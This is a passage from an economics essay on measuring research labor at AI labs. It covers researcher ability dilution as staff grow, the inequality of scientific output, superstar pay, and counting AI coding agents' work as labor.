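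Averaging over several years would smooth some of the jumps, and the payroll-weighted index removes the effect of a higher valuation if that valuation raises everyone's pay in the same proportion. Otherwise, the size of the error depends mostly on labor's cost share. Suppose a lab's pay grows as MiniMax's did in the year to the first half of 2026, the outside wage rises by 5 percent, and efficiency triples. If labor is the only input, the return to research is 1.8 with share awards in the payroll and 3.9 without them. If compute also triples and labor has a cost share of 20 percent, the return is 1.10 with share awards and 1.17 without.

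## When the research workforce grows, does average ability fall?

Payrolls don't show whether this year's recruits are as good as last year's. If a growing workforce takes in weaker people, headcount grows faster than research labor, and measured productivity falls even if ideas are no harder to find. This is a composition effect, a change in average ability caused by a change in who does the research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers roughly halved between 1960 and 2017.

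### How people sort themselves into research

The estimate uses the Roy model, which goes back to a 1951 article by the economist A. D. Roy. In the model, people differ in how good they would be at each kind of work, and each takes the job that is best for them, counting both pay and enjoyment. When research starts to pay better, it draws in people who were already close to choosing it, whom economists call marginal workers. Average ability falls if they are weaker researchers than the existing ones.

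Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each produce ten units of research a year. Higher pay attracts another 100, who produce six units each, so the average falls to eight. But the newcomers can be stronger than the existing researchers. Someone who would make an outstanding physicist may earn even more as a trader, and will stay in finance until research pays enough. If most newcomers are like this, the average rises. The model allows either result, so we need data to tell which one occurs.

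In Ekerdt and Wu's version, people first decide whether to go to college, based on a general ability that is useful in any graduate job. Graduates then choose between research and other work, based on how good they are at each. Research can therefore grow because more people go to college or because more graduates choose research, and these can affect average ability differently.

The composition effect lasts only as long as researchers are a growing share of the workforce. If the population doubles and the same percentage of people do research, their average ability stays the same. Duplicated effort, which λ measures in the law of motion, depends on the number of researchers and would keep getting worse as that number grew. Ekerdt and Wu argue that the two effects can be distinguished using pay, because recruiting from further down the range of ability widens the spread of researchers' earnings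 and duplication does not.

### The evidence from American earnings

The census records people's occupations but not whether they do research. Ekerdt and Wu use the National Survey of College Graduates, which asks people about their main activity at work. They count scientists, engineers and workers in related occupations whose main activity is research or development. They then apply each occupation's share of researchers to census data going back to 1960.

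By this count, the number of researchers rose about sixfold by 2017, and their share of the labor force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. That share grew only because more workers had college degrees. Graduates went from 10 to 37 percent of the labor force, while the share of graduates who did research fell from 5.6 to about 3.7 percent. In 18 rich countries between 1980 and 2010, researchers also became a larger share of the population but a smaller share of graduates.

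Ekerdt and Wu test whether marginal researchers are weaker by looking at people who moved into or out of research. The survey followed some respondents from 2010 to 2013 and others from 2013 to 2015. About 24 percent of researchers left research between surveys, and before leaving they earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed. Graduates who moved into research had earned almost 20 percent more than those who stayed in other work. If the people who switched were nearly indifferent between research and other work, the marginal researcher is weaker than the average researcher but stronger than the average graduate in other work.

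The other main evidence is that pay became more unequal among researchers and among other graduates. In the model, this happens because colleges admit people from further down the range of ability, so a larger rise in pay inequality implies a larger gap in ability between the newcomers and earlier graduates.

Ekerdt and Wu choose the model's parameters to match these patterns and find that average researcher ability fell by 48.9 percent. Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of college. In the model, people go to college in order of general ability, so the estimate mostly compares the top tenth of the workforce with the top 37 percent. The choice between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised average ability, because a smaller share of graduates went into research and those who did were better suited to it.

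Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of the fall in average ability has changed between versions of their paper. In May 2024 they put it at about 60 percent, and a later draft with the same end date for its data put it at 49 percent. In the appendix to the final version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extend the data to 2021 and get 52.6 percent. The margin of error from sampling is only a few percentage points, so the difference between the two drafts is a better indication of the real uncertainty.

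### What the fall does to the return to research

With λ set to one, the law of motion applies to the total ability of all researchers, which is the number of researchers times their average ability. The return to research is then

return = growth of technology / (growth of headcount + growth of average ability)

Falling ability makes the last term negative, which shrinks the denominator and raises the estimated return. The technology improved at the same pace as before but with less research labor than the headcount suggests, so each unit of labor must have achieved more.

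Ekerdt and Wu's main example assumes that technology in the whole economy improves by 1.5 percent a year and that the number of researchers grows by 2.6 percent. The return is 0.58 if average ability is constant. A fall of 48.9 percent over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year, so quality-adjusted labor grew by only 1.4 percent a year and the return is about 1.07. (The paper gives the annual fall as 0.86 percent, which is just the total divided by 57, but its results match the higher, compounded rate.)

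In Jones's growth model, long-run growth in income per person equals the return multiplied by the rate of population growth. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, the correction raises predicted long-run growth from 0.58 to 1.08 percent a year, a factor of 1.85. The May 2024 draft had a larger fall in average ability and a factor of 2.6. With the final version's 52.6 percent fall and the same growth in headcount, the factor would be about 1.9.

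The 2.6 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own count of researchers, since a sixfold rise over 57 years is about 3.1 percent a year. At that rate, the correction raises the return from 0.48 to 0.77, a multiple of 1.6, which is still large but no longer takes the return above one.

These results also matter for the measure used by Bloom and colleagues, which divides research spending by the graduate wage. That wage grows too slowly if graduates become less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu point out that if researchers' ability falls at the same rate as other graduates', the two declines cancel out and the measure gives a headcount.

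They estimate that pay for a fixed amount of ability grew about 1.2 percentage points a year faster than the average wage. Bloom and colleagues' check, which uses a wage that grows 1 point a year faster, is therefore close to the correction needed.

### How much of the fall to believe

The 49 percent figure depends far more on the growth in pay inequality than on the pay gap between people who left research and those who stayed. In the final version, making that gap 10 percent larger changes the estimated fall in ability by less than 1 percent. If a tenth of the growth in inequality had causes other than selection, the estimated fall would be around 45 percent instead of 52.6 percent.

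Other causes probably contributed to the rise in pay inequality among graduates, because pay also became more unequal, though by less, among workers without degrees. New technology or changes in how employers set pay could have widened the gaps among graduates even if selection had not changed. Ekerdt and Wu considered subtracting the trend among workers without degrees but did not, because they think that trend mostly reflects forces specific to that group. They acknowledge that they are assuming selection caused the whole increase among graduates. They also note that other forces could have made pay more equal, in which case they would be underestimating the fall in average ability.

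People also probably haven't gone to college strictly in order of ability. In 1960 many able people didn't go because they were poor, or because colleges and employers discriminated against them. When such barriers fall, the new students can be as able as those already there, or more so. Ekerdt and Wu address part of this by estimating the model with separate barriers by sex, race and birthplace. As an extreme case, they also attribute all differences between these groups to ability. Average ability then falls by 53.1 percent when they use sex and race. When they use birthplace, for which the data start in 1970, it falls by 31.7 percent instead of 37.6, because immigrants became a larger share of researchers. But this version implies that the average immigrant is 85 percent more able than the average American-born worker, which Ekerdt and Wu find implausible.

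Other research gives some support to the size of the estimate. The economists Carneiro and Lee found that the American college wage premium would have been about 30 percent higher if graduates' average ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000. Ekerdt and Wu's model gives 32 percent. The match makes the model's treatment of college expansion, which drives the result, more credible, but it provides little evidence about researchers in particular.

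Test scores are a useful check because they don't depend on pay. The final version compares two groups of young Americans, whom government surveys began following in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores than those in the earlier group, while other workers' scores showed no such change. We would expect this pattern if science and engineering had drawn in weaker people, though the test measures general skills and many scientists and engineers don't do research.

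The evidence from patents is weaker. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s drew about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. But in any given year, the inventors who started later have less experience. Ekerdt and Wu concede that they can't separate the effect of starting later from the effect of having less experience, and note that average experience was similar across the groups. Similar averages don't solve the problem, because the adjustment compares inventors within the same year.

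Danish data provide a more direct test. *Tapping into Talent* (Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, 2025) uses records of who obtains a PhD and who becomes an inventor, along with IQ scores and parental income. According to Ekerdt and Wu, it shows that the average IQ of PhD students dropped substantially when enrollment expanded after a policy change in 2002.

The Danish result is valuable because ability was measured before these people earned anything as researchers, and because the expansion followed a known change in policy. It doesn't show how much research output per person fell, since IQ is only part of what makes a good researcher. Akcigit and colleagues build their model around differences in talent, financial resources and preferences. If lack of money keeps talented people out of research, the effect of an expansion on average ability depends on who gets the new places.

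The average ability of American researchers has probably fallen substantially since 1960. The estimate of one half is much less certain, because it depends on treating nearly all of the growth in inequality as a sign of weaker recruits.

### Dilution or attraction at AI labs

Anthropic grew from 300 employees in late 2023 to roughly 5,300 at its latest count. The average ability of its researchers has probably changed, but the American evidence is a poor guide to whether it rose or fell. Most of the decline that Ekerdt and Wu find comes from the expansion of college, whereas AI labs recruit people who already have degrees, often advanced ones. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, there is only weak selection between research and other graduate jobs.

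Selection within a specialty could still be strong. A lab that hires the best people it can find and then grows tenfold has to hire people it ranked lower, and how far average ability falls depends on how skewed ability is at the top. A fall is more likely if few people have the skills the lab needs, such as experience with very large training runs. It is less likely if the lab was at first too small, too short of money or too little known to hire most of the best people. By Ekerdt and Wu's definition, America has about two million researchers, so a lab with a few thousand could in principle grow a lot without lowering its standards.

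High pay could also raise average ability by drawing people from finance, physics or other software companies. Some of the earliest staff at AI labs presumably joined out of interest in the subject, while people with better-paid alternatives stayed away. In *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services*, Shu finds that American workers who moved from manufacturing into professional services earned more than the people already working there, while those who moved into education, health and public services earned less. Expansion therefore has no fixed effect on average ability, even among service industries in one country.

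A lab that recruits strong people from other fields can still lower the average ability of its research staff if the newcomers are less good at AI research than the people already there, at least until they have learned the job. In the American survey, graduates who moved into research between 2013 and 2015 had been among the better-paid people in their previous line of work, but they earned about 6 percent less than established researchers.

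Suppose a lab doubles its research staff in a year while algorithmic efficiency triples. The table shows the return to research for three levels of ability among the new hires. The last column also includes compute, assuming that it triples too and that labor's cost share is 20 percent.

| Newcomers' average ability, relative to existing staff | Growth of quality-adjusted labor | Return, labor only | Return, labor and compute |
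|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1.6-fold | 2.3 | 1.13 |
| 100 percent | 2.0-fold | 1.6 | 1.08 |
| 150 percent | 2.5-fold | 1.2 | 1.03 |

A headcount gives the middle row in every case, so it understates the return if hiring dilutes ability and overstates it if hiring attracts stronger people.

The correction also affects forecasts. If productivity per head fell partly because labs hired weaker people, that part of the decline would end when hiring slowed. It would not apply to copies of an AI system, which don't become less able as a lab runs more of them.

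### What data could settle it

Average pay alone can't show whether newcomers are stronger or weaker than existing researchers, because it also changes with the price of talent. Following the same researchers over time would help. If people who were already at the lab get 40 percent raises with no change in role or skill, the price of talent has probably risen by about 40 percent. A larger rise in average pay would suggest that newcomers are stronger, and a smaller one that they are weaker. Researchers also improve with experience, so the raises they would normally get for it have to be subtracted first.

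Labs could also compare what successive groups of recruits had achieved before they joined, and how they performed after the same time in the job. Interview scores would be useful if interviewers kept to the same standard. There is some evidence that assessments at entry can predict later performance. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* reports that the MIT admissions committee's rankings of applicants to its economics PhD program were a remarkably strong predictor of long-run research success. But ranking applicants within a single year can't show whether that year's group is better than the previous one. To compare years, a lab would need to give recruits from several years the same test, or have the same people judge their work without knowing when they joined.

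Records of departures are harder to interpret. Ekerdt and Wu assume that the people who leave research are the marginal ones, and the lower pay of those who leave is consistent with this. But at a single employer, the best people may leave first because they have the best offers. National Affairs' *Who Learns What* summarizes research on a 2022 Florida policy that weakened tenure at public universities. More professors left, particularly high-performing researchers, and the research output of new hires declined. An AI lab's records would need to separate people who leave research altogether from those who join a rival or start a company, since the second group may be well above average.

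Using pay to measure ability assumes that a researcher who earns twice as much does twice as much research. But researchers may accept lower pay for interesting work or academic freedom, and may earn very little from a discovery that many others use. People who leave research may have been paid less because they were a bad match with their employer, not because they were weak researchers.

The problem is worse at AI labs. If rivals compete for a few researchers with enormous offers, pay becomes more unequal even if the lab has hired no one and nobody's ability has changed. Ekerdt and Wu's method would attribute the added inequality to weaker recruits.

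## How much a few top researchers should count

A handful of AI researchers earn tens of millions of dollars a year. Each of them counts as much as dozens of colleagues in a measure weighted by pay, but as one person in a headcount. Choosing between these measures requires some idea of how unequal researchers' contributions are, and most of the evidence on that comes from counts of papers and citations.

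### A few authors write many of the papers

In 1926 Alfred Lotka studied 6,891 authors who had published between 1907 and 1916 and were listed in *Chemical Abstracts*. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the book *The Science of Science*, he found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly with the square of n:

authors with n papers ≈ authors with one paper / n²

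For every 100 authors with a single paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price later claimed that about 6 percent of scientists write half of all papers. Lotka's law is compatible with this but doesn't imply any fixed share, because so much of the total comes from the most prolific authors. About 7.5 percent of authors write half of the papers if the top author has 100, but only about 2.5 percent do if the top author has 1,000. Price also proposed a more general rule, now called Price's law, that half of the papers come from the square root of the number of authors, which would be 10 people in a field of 100 but only 100 in a field of 10,000.

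Research output is just as unequal in more recent figures for science as a whole. Among 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011, fewer than 1 percent published at least one paper every year. This group wrote or co-wrote 41.7 percent of all papers and 87.1 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations.

The evidence on AI authors is thinner. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina, 2019) examines 9,734 AI papers from 2008 to 2017 and reports that the inverse-square law holds. But its sample comes from a database search for "artificial intelligence", a phrase that many machine learning papers don't use. Its figure of 31,803 scientists is also the total number of names on the papers, so someone with five papers is counted five times. It mentions a 1979 study of computer science in which the number of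 authors with n papers fell with the cube of n instead of the square, and a reply arguing that the square fits if one includes enough journals. The hiring formula below shows that a lab that expands gets far more research from its new staff if the cube is right.

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) has better data on computer science papers posted to arXiv. It divides each paper equally among its authors, so someone with three co-authors gets a quarter of a paper. By this count, 2,512 people produced more than four papers each in 2025. The figures imply that this group, 0.8 percent of about 309,000 active authors, produced about 11 percent of the total. Under Price's law, the top 556 authors would have produced half.

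Part of the gap comes from the method. Output is less unequal in a single year than over a career, and splitting the credit for each paper among its authors removes much of the credit that senior people get from signing many papers. But inequality is rising: between 2021 and 2025, the variance of researchers' output of first-author papers grew ten times as fast as the average.

### Credit and contribution

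CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compiled three lists of the 100 leading AI researchers in the United States from 2010 to 2021, ranked by number of papers, by citations and by h-index, which combines the two. The most prolific author averaged 75 papers a year, and CSET acknowledges doubts about whether anyone can contribute meaningfully to that many. The lists have 300 places but contain only 217 different people, so who counts as a star depends heavily on the measure. Of the 100 most-cited researchers, 61 worked in industry, a much larger share than on the other two lists.

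As teams grow, each researcher can more easily get credit for more papers. In the arXiv data, the average computer scientist appeared on 53 percent more papers a year in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2012. But the number of authors per paper grew by 80 percent, so when Li and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors, they found that output per author had fallen by 15 percent.

Another problem with citations is that researchers tend to cite papers that are already well known. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a research summary from a careers advice organization, points out that citations could be extremely unequal even if scientific ability were not. Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) reports that the most-cited 1 percent of authors in the natural, health and agricultural sciences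 received 14 percent of citations in 2000 and 21 percent in 2015. The underlying study suggests that larger teams may be one reason.

In computer science the change was more abrupt. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured inequality in citations with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everything has an equal share and close to one if a single item has nearly everything. It was flat for years, then rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It more likely rose because the field converged on one family of methods and everyone cited the same papers, since researchers' abilities can't have become so much more unequal in a few years.

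Luck also widens the gaps in researchers' output. As 80,000 Hours notes, a lottery has very unequal results even though every ticket had the same chance. Of the 2,512 most productive arXiv authors in 2025, only 558 had passed the same threshold in 2021, and 242 had posted no computer science paper there in 2021. Some of this turnover reflects differences in career stage, but it still makes past output a rough guide to future output, which is what matters to a lab.

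Past performance is a guide to future output, however. 80,000 Hours found that scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, predict later publications, and that early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after accounting for luck. It guesses that future output is still very unequal in some important fields, though typically less so than past output.

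There is also good reason to expect large real differences. The physicist William Shockley studied publication records in American national laboratories and proposed that a paper requires success at eight separate steps, such as finding a good problem, making progress on it and knowing when to stop. If the chances of success multiply, a researcher who is twice as good at three of the steps publishes eight times as much. The result is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. Modest advantages in several skills would then produce a large advantage in research, without any exceptional talent.

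### What happens when a star is gone

Publication records show who wrote the paper reporting a discovery, but not what would have happened without them. Economists have tried to find out by studying cases where scientists died or lost their jobs.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found that when an eminent scientist died, the quality-adjusted output of the scientist's collaborators fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The loss depended more on whether the collaborators worked on ideas similar to the star's than on whether they worked nearby. If a star had 20 active collaborators, a decline of that size would equal losing the work of one to one and a half of them, in addition to the star's own research.

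In a later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the narrow subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist had survived. After a death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 percent, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

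Within five years the newcomers had fully made up for the collaborators' decline. They mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier research, and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. Outsiders had apparently stayed away less because the stars controlled grants or journals than because few people wanted to challenge them.

The counts leave out papers that the stars themselves wrote, so they show only the stars' effect on other people, not their whole contribution. The study also doesn't measure what the newcomers' previous fields lost when they moved. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to fields organized differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, which depends on very expensive equipment. Frontier AI is more like particle physics than the life sciences in this respect.

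Evidence from an earlier period suggests that losing stars can do lasting damage. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) studied the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany and the bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted, while losing 10 percent of the facilities temporarily reduced it by 0.05 standard deviations. Losing stars reduced output much more. In a summary for LSE, Waldinger cautions that research now relies far more on costly equipment, so it isn't clear how much these results apply today.

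The German and American findings can be reconciled because Waldinger followed the universities that lost people, whereas the study of 452 deaths followed subfields, which anyone could enter. An AI lab that loses a star is in the same position as the German universities. For the frontier as a whole, a departure to a rival isn't a loss, and if a star leaves research altogether, someone else may take up the problem. The same person can therefore deserve more weight in an estimate for one lab than in one for the whole field.

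### Hiring the best people from a pool

To calculate how much labor a lab gains as it hires further down its ranking, one has to assume a shape for the top of the ability distribution. A common choice is a Pareto tail. In a pool of M people, the share whose ability exceeds x is then

share above x = (m / x)^a

where m is a minimum level of ability and a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means greater inequality at the top. If a is 2, a quarter as many people exceed any level as exceed half that level.

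Suppose a lab can rank everyone in the pool and hires the best N. The weakest person it hires has an ability x for which the share above x is N/M, which gives

ability of the weakest hire = m · (M / N)^(1/a)

In a Pareto distribution with a above one, the average ability of everyone above a cutoff is the cutoff times a/(a − 1). Multiplying this average by the number of people hired gives the lab's total ability:

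total ability = [a / (a − 1)] · m · N^(1 − 1/a) · M^(1/a)

The bracket and m are constants, so growth in total ability depends only on the last two terms. If a is 2 and the pool is fixed, ten times the staff gives √10, or about 3.2, times the labor, so average ability falls by 68 percent. But the two exponents add up to one, so if the pool also grows tenfold, labor grows tenfold and average ability does not change.

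The formula is also simple in growth rates:

growth of labor = (1 − 1/a) · growth of staff + (1/a) · growth of the pool

The standard headcount is right only if the pool grows as fast as the staff or a is very large. If a is 2 and staff doubles in a year while the pool stays the same size, labor increases only 1.4-fold. If algorithmic efficiency triples in that year and labor is the only input, the return to research is 3.2, twice the 1.6 that a headcount gives.

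### Which exponent to use

Lotka's law describes the number of authors with exactly n papers. The exponent for the number with at least n papers is lower by one, so his exponent of 2 corresponds to an a of 1, and the exponent of 3 from the 1979 computer science study corresponds to an a of 2. At an a of 1, the formula for total ability fails because the average is infinite. One can still add up abilities by rank, with the second-best person half as good as the best, the third-best a third as good, and so on. Going from 100 researchers to 1,000 then raises total ability only 1.4-fold, and the best person does 19 percent of the work in the 100-person lab. That is hard to believe of any large organization, which is a reason not to use raw paper counts as a measure of ability.

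Another way to estimate a is from the shares of output given above. In a Pareto distribution, the top fraction p of people account for p^(1 − 1/a) of the total. The table applies this formula to each share and to a figure from 80,000 Hours for ordinary jobs. It also shows what ten times the staff would add if ability were as unequal as measured output.

| Measure | Top group's share | Implied a | Labor from ten times the staff, fixed pool |
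|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, scientists who publish every year | 1 percent have 42 percent | 1.2 | 1.5-fold |
| All papers, Price's claim | 6 percent have 50 percent | 1.3 | 1.8-fold |
| Citations in 2015 | 1 percent have 21 percent | 1.5 | 2.2-fold |
| Citations in 2000 | 1 percent have 14 percent | 1.7 | 2.7-fold |
| Computer science papers on arXiv in 2025, divided among authors | 0.8 percent have 11 percent | 1.8 | 2.8-fold |
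| Output in ordinary jobs | 1 percent have 3 to 4 percent | 3.3 to 4.2 | 5.0- to 5.8-fold |

The measures most exposed to shared credit give the lowest exponents. The arXiv figure, which divides each paper among its authors, is close to an a of 2. The right value is probably higher, because luck makes past output more unequal than the ability a lab can recognize when it hires. An a of 2 therefore seems a reasonable guess for a case of strong dilution, though nobody has measured it for frontier labs.

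The Pareto shape may be wrong. 80,000 Hours found that lognormal distributions usually fit better, though it is often impossible to tell the two apart. A lognormal distribution has fewer extreme outliers, so a lab gains more labor by hiring beyond the very top. If the top 1 percent account for 9 percent of total ability, close to the arXiv figure, a lab that expands tenfold from the top 0.1 percent of the pool to the top 1 percent gets 5.0 times the labor under a lognormal distribution, but only 3.3 times under a Pareto distribution. Another tenfold expansion, to the top 10 percent of the lognormal pool, multiplies labor by only 4.2, so dilution gets worse as the lab keeps hiring.

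### How fast the pool grows

The pool of potential AI researchers has grown. By Li and colleagues' figures, arXiv had about 156,000 active computer science authors in 2021 and 309,000 in 2025, growth of 19 percent a year. If the hiring pool grew at that rate and a is 2, a lab that doubles its staff in a year gets 1.5 times the labor, and the return in the example above is 2.5. The correction is much smaller when labor is only 20 percent of research costs and compute triples. The return is then 1.14, compared with 1.08 using a headcount and 1.16 assuming a fixed pool.

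The number of authors could overstate growth in the number of top researchers. The formula works only if the number of outstanding people grows as fast as the total. New arXiv authors produced about a third as much in 2025 as people who had also been active in 2021, and many are presumably students. But about three quarters of new arXiv authors in computer science between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Lu and colleagues also found that more than half of the computer scientists who changed subfield moved into AI. Researchers around the 82nd percentile by number of publications were the most likely to make that move, so AI has been drawing in fairly established researchers as well as beginners.

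Labs also compete for the same people, so if five labs each double their staff, the relevant N is their combined staff. A small lab may have to hire from far down the ranking because its rivals already employ the top researchers. If it grows by hiring from those rivals instead, the average ability of its staff needn't fall.

The formula probably exaggerates dilution because no lab hires in strict order of ability. Anthropic's staff grew about 18-fold, from 300 in late 2023 to roughly 5,300. With an a of 2 and a fixed pool, its labor would have grown only 4.2-fold, and its average employee would now be about a quarter as able as before. But this calculation assumes that the original 300 were the best people in the pool, when many of the best worked at OpenAI, Google or a university. It also counts Anthropic's sales staff as researchers. A lab that hired from the pool at random would have no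 dilution as it grew, and real labs fall somewhere in between. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate for American researchers doesn't help in choosing a, because it mostly reflects the expansion of college education.

### Pay and the superstar effect

Pay would be a more direct guide than papers if it matched researchers' contributions, but Shockley found that it didn't. Output in the laboratories he studied varied by orders of magnitude, while the highest-paid employees earned at most 50 to 100 percent more than their peers. If papers were a fair measure of their work, weighting by pay would have given the top researchers of that period far too little weight.

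In AI the pay gap is now much larger. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough annual pay figures ranging from $50,000 for postdocs to over $30 million for stars, a 600-fold difference. Most researchers at frontier labs earn around $1 million, so a star makes at least ten times as much as most colleagues. The estimates for postdocs and professors come from surveys, and those for ordinary lab researchers come from a salary website. The figure for stars is based on news reports, which probably favor the largest offers.

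Such gaps don't require equally large differences in ability. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why small differences in talent can lead to large differences in income. Epoch AI calls this the superstar effect, and it depends on two conditions.

In some occupations, a single person's work can reach a large market. A singer can sell the same recording to millions of people, while a plumber can fix only one sink at a time. Epoch AI reports that earnings at the 90th percentile are 4.2 times the median for actors and 1.4 times the median for truck drivers.

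The other condition is that quantity doesn't easily make up for quality. Two concerts by a lesser singer are a poor replacement for one by the singer you wanted to hear. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* describes the same two conditions in Rosen's account. But Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, argues that Rosen's formal model doesn't require the second one. In that model, the most talented earn disproportionately more because they sell more. Perri adds poor substitutes and uncertain production to explain why pay would also rise disproportionately with talent for the same amount of work.

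Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and a few models serve all of them, so one improvement to a model can reach everyone at once. Labs are also short of compute, which limits how many ideas they can test no matter how many people they hire.

Suppose a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue needs one person to lead the training of its next model. The best candidate would raise revenue by 1.1 percent and the second-best by 1.0 percent, a difference of $20 million a year. If the second-best candidate would take the job for $2 million a year, the lab could pay the best one up to $22 million, or 11 times as much for someone who is 10 percent better. A lab with a tenth of the revenue could pay the same person at most $4 million.

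### Three insights or two

Epoch AI gives an example of why a lab can't replace a superstar researcher by hiring more very good ones. In it, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring a second very good researcher doesn't help much, because both learn from the same two experiments, and the lab still misses what the superstar would have learned from the third.

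In this example the superstar is 1.5 times as productive as a very good colleague, so a ten-to-one pay gap would greatly exaggerate the difference. The example also shows that the usual way of adding up labor can fail. Two very good researchers together have more ability than one superstar on any sensible scale, yet they produce less. Tadepalli makes a similar objection, that no number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford. A second superstar who sees the same three insights would add nothing either. A person's contribution therefore depends on who else is at the lab, and no fixed weight can be right for every lab.

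The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that very good researchers all notice the same things. If each instead had an independent 20 percent chance of learning from any given experiment, two of them would learn from 3.6 of the ten on average, more than the superstar's three. Real colleagues are somewhere in between, since they read the same papers but have different backgrounds. The more their insights differ, the better a simple sum of abilities works, and the less reason a lab has to pay one researcher ten times as much as another.

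### What pay weights would overstate

Weighting by pay gives stars too much influence on measured labor growth. Suppose a lab has 10 stars who earn $30 million each and 990 other researchers who earn $1 million each, and it hires another 10 stars at the same pay. The payroll-weighted index rises by 24 percent, because the stars make up almost a quarter of the payroll before the hiring and more than a third afterward. If each star does three times as much research as a colleague, labor has grown by only 3 percent, which is much closer to the 1 percent growth in headcount.

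The error grows if top pay rises. The 10 stars would make up 3 percent of the original payroll at $3 million each and 23 percent at $30 million each.

Competition can widen the gap between what researchers are paid and what they contribute. Epoch AI describes a race in which labs expect an enormous prize for automating much of human work first, so even a slight improvement in their chances may seem worth a great deal. Meta reportedly offered packages of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI. If one of them moves, Meta may gain, but much of that gain is OpenAI's loss. Labs may also be wrong about how much researcher quality matters, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

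The same issue affects forecasts of automated research. If a 100-fold pay gap reflected a 100-fold gap in research quality, an AI system that matched a top researcher would speed up progress far more than one that matched an average researcher. If most of the gap comes from the superstar effect, the first system's advantage would be much smaller.

### The case for a large weight

Because of the superstar effect, a small gap in ability can produce a large gap in pay, but the gap in ability may also be large. Epoch AI notes that if research ability is the product of many skills, it would have a lognormal distribution, much as in Shockley's model. Pay would then be very unequal because contributions are. The pay data look similar in both cases, and there is no good independent measure of researcher quality. One candidate is RE-Bench, a set of research tasks from the evaluation group METR, but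 its tasks are small and isolated, while lab projects involve millions of lines of code and many people.

Labs also pay stars for contributions that comparisons of individual research skill don't capture. Many stars manage teams. Noam Brown, one of the best-known researchers at OpenAI, recently described himself as a manager there. Someone who makes 50 colleagues 10 percent more productive adds as much as five researchers, and the lasting losses among collaborators of scientists who died suggest that such effects are real. A measure of research labor should include this contribution but count it only once, either in the manager's weight or in the team's output.

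Top researchers also know things rivals want to know, such as the results of expensive experiments. This can justify a very high offer from a lab that hasn't run them. But the knowledge is valuable mainly when the person arrives, while the pay may continue for years. Moving this knowledge from one lab to another may save some duplicated work, but it doesn't increase the total amount of research labor at the frontier.

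The strongest reason to give top researchers a large weight is that a few people decide how the lab uses its compute. Anthropic's research compute cost roughly $24 billion a year at the rate estimated earlier for the third quarter of 2026. Someone whose judgment makes those experiments 1 percent more productive is worth about $240 million a year to the company, eight times the pay of a researcher who earns $30 million. On this view, even the highest salaries could understate what the best researchers contribute.

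That value depends on the compute budget as well as the person. With a tenth of the compute, the same judgment would be worth $24 million. A top researcher's pay could therefore rise tenfold as the lab buys more chips, without any change in ability or effort. Dividing payroll by an outside wage would then count the extra chips twice, once as compute and once as labor.

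## Counting AI agents as research labor

AI labs now use AI agents for work that their researchers used to do by hand. Agents are language models set up to carry out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. Headcounts and payrolls don't include this work. Its cost is part of the compute bill, but usually isn't separated from the cost of computing for experiments. Counting agents as labor requires a unit for their work and a rate for converting that unit into researchers.

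### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

The most detailed public figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026). OpenAI measured how long its research staff's coding agents ran and converted the total into eight-hour workdays. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, and that the count includes subagents, which other agents start to handle parts of a task. Four agents running in parallel for 6.2 hours would reach that total.

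Before June 2026, total agent time was still below total human time, so the ratio of agent to human time at least tripled in about two and a half months. It doubled every month and a half or faster.

Agent use varies widely among researchers. At the API prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day in mid-August, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) describes a few users who are comfortable running many agents, while most use them more sparingly and hesitantly. These few users probably account for most of the 3.1 average.

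OpenAI notes that its data cover most but not all agent use, so the true ratio is somewhat higher. It also counts managers and people who build research infrastructure as researchers. The ratio assumes an eight-hour workday. If the staff work ten hours a day, each human hour comes with 2.5 agent-hours instead of 3.1.

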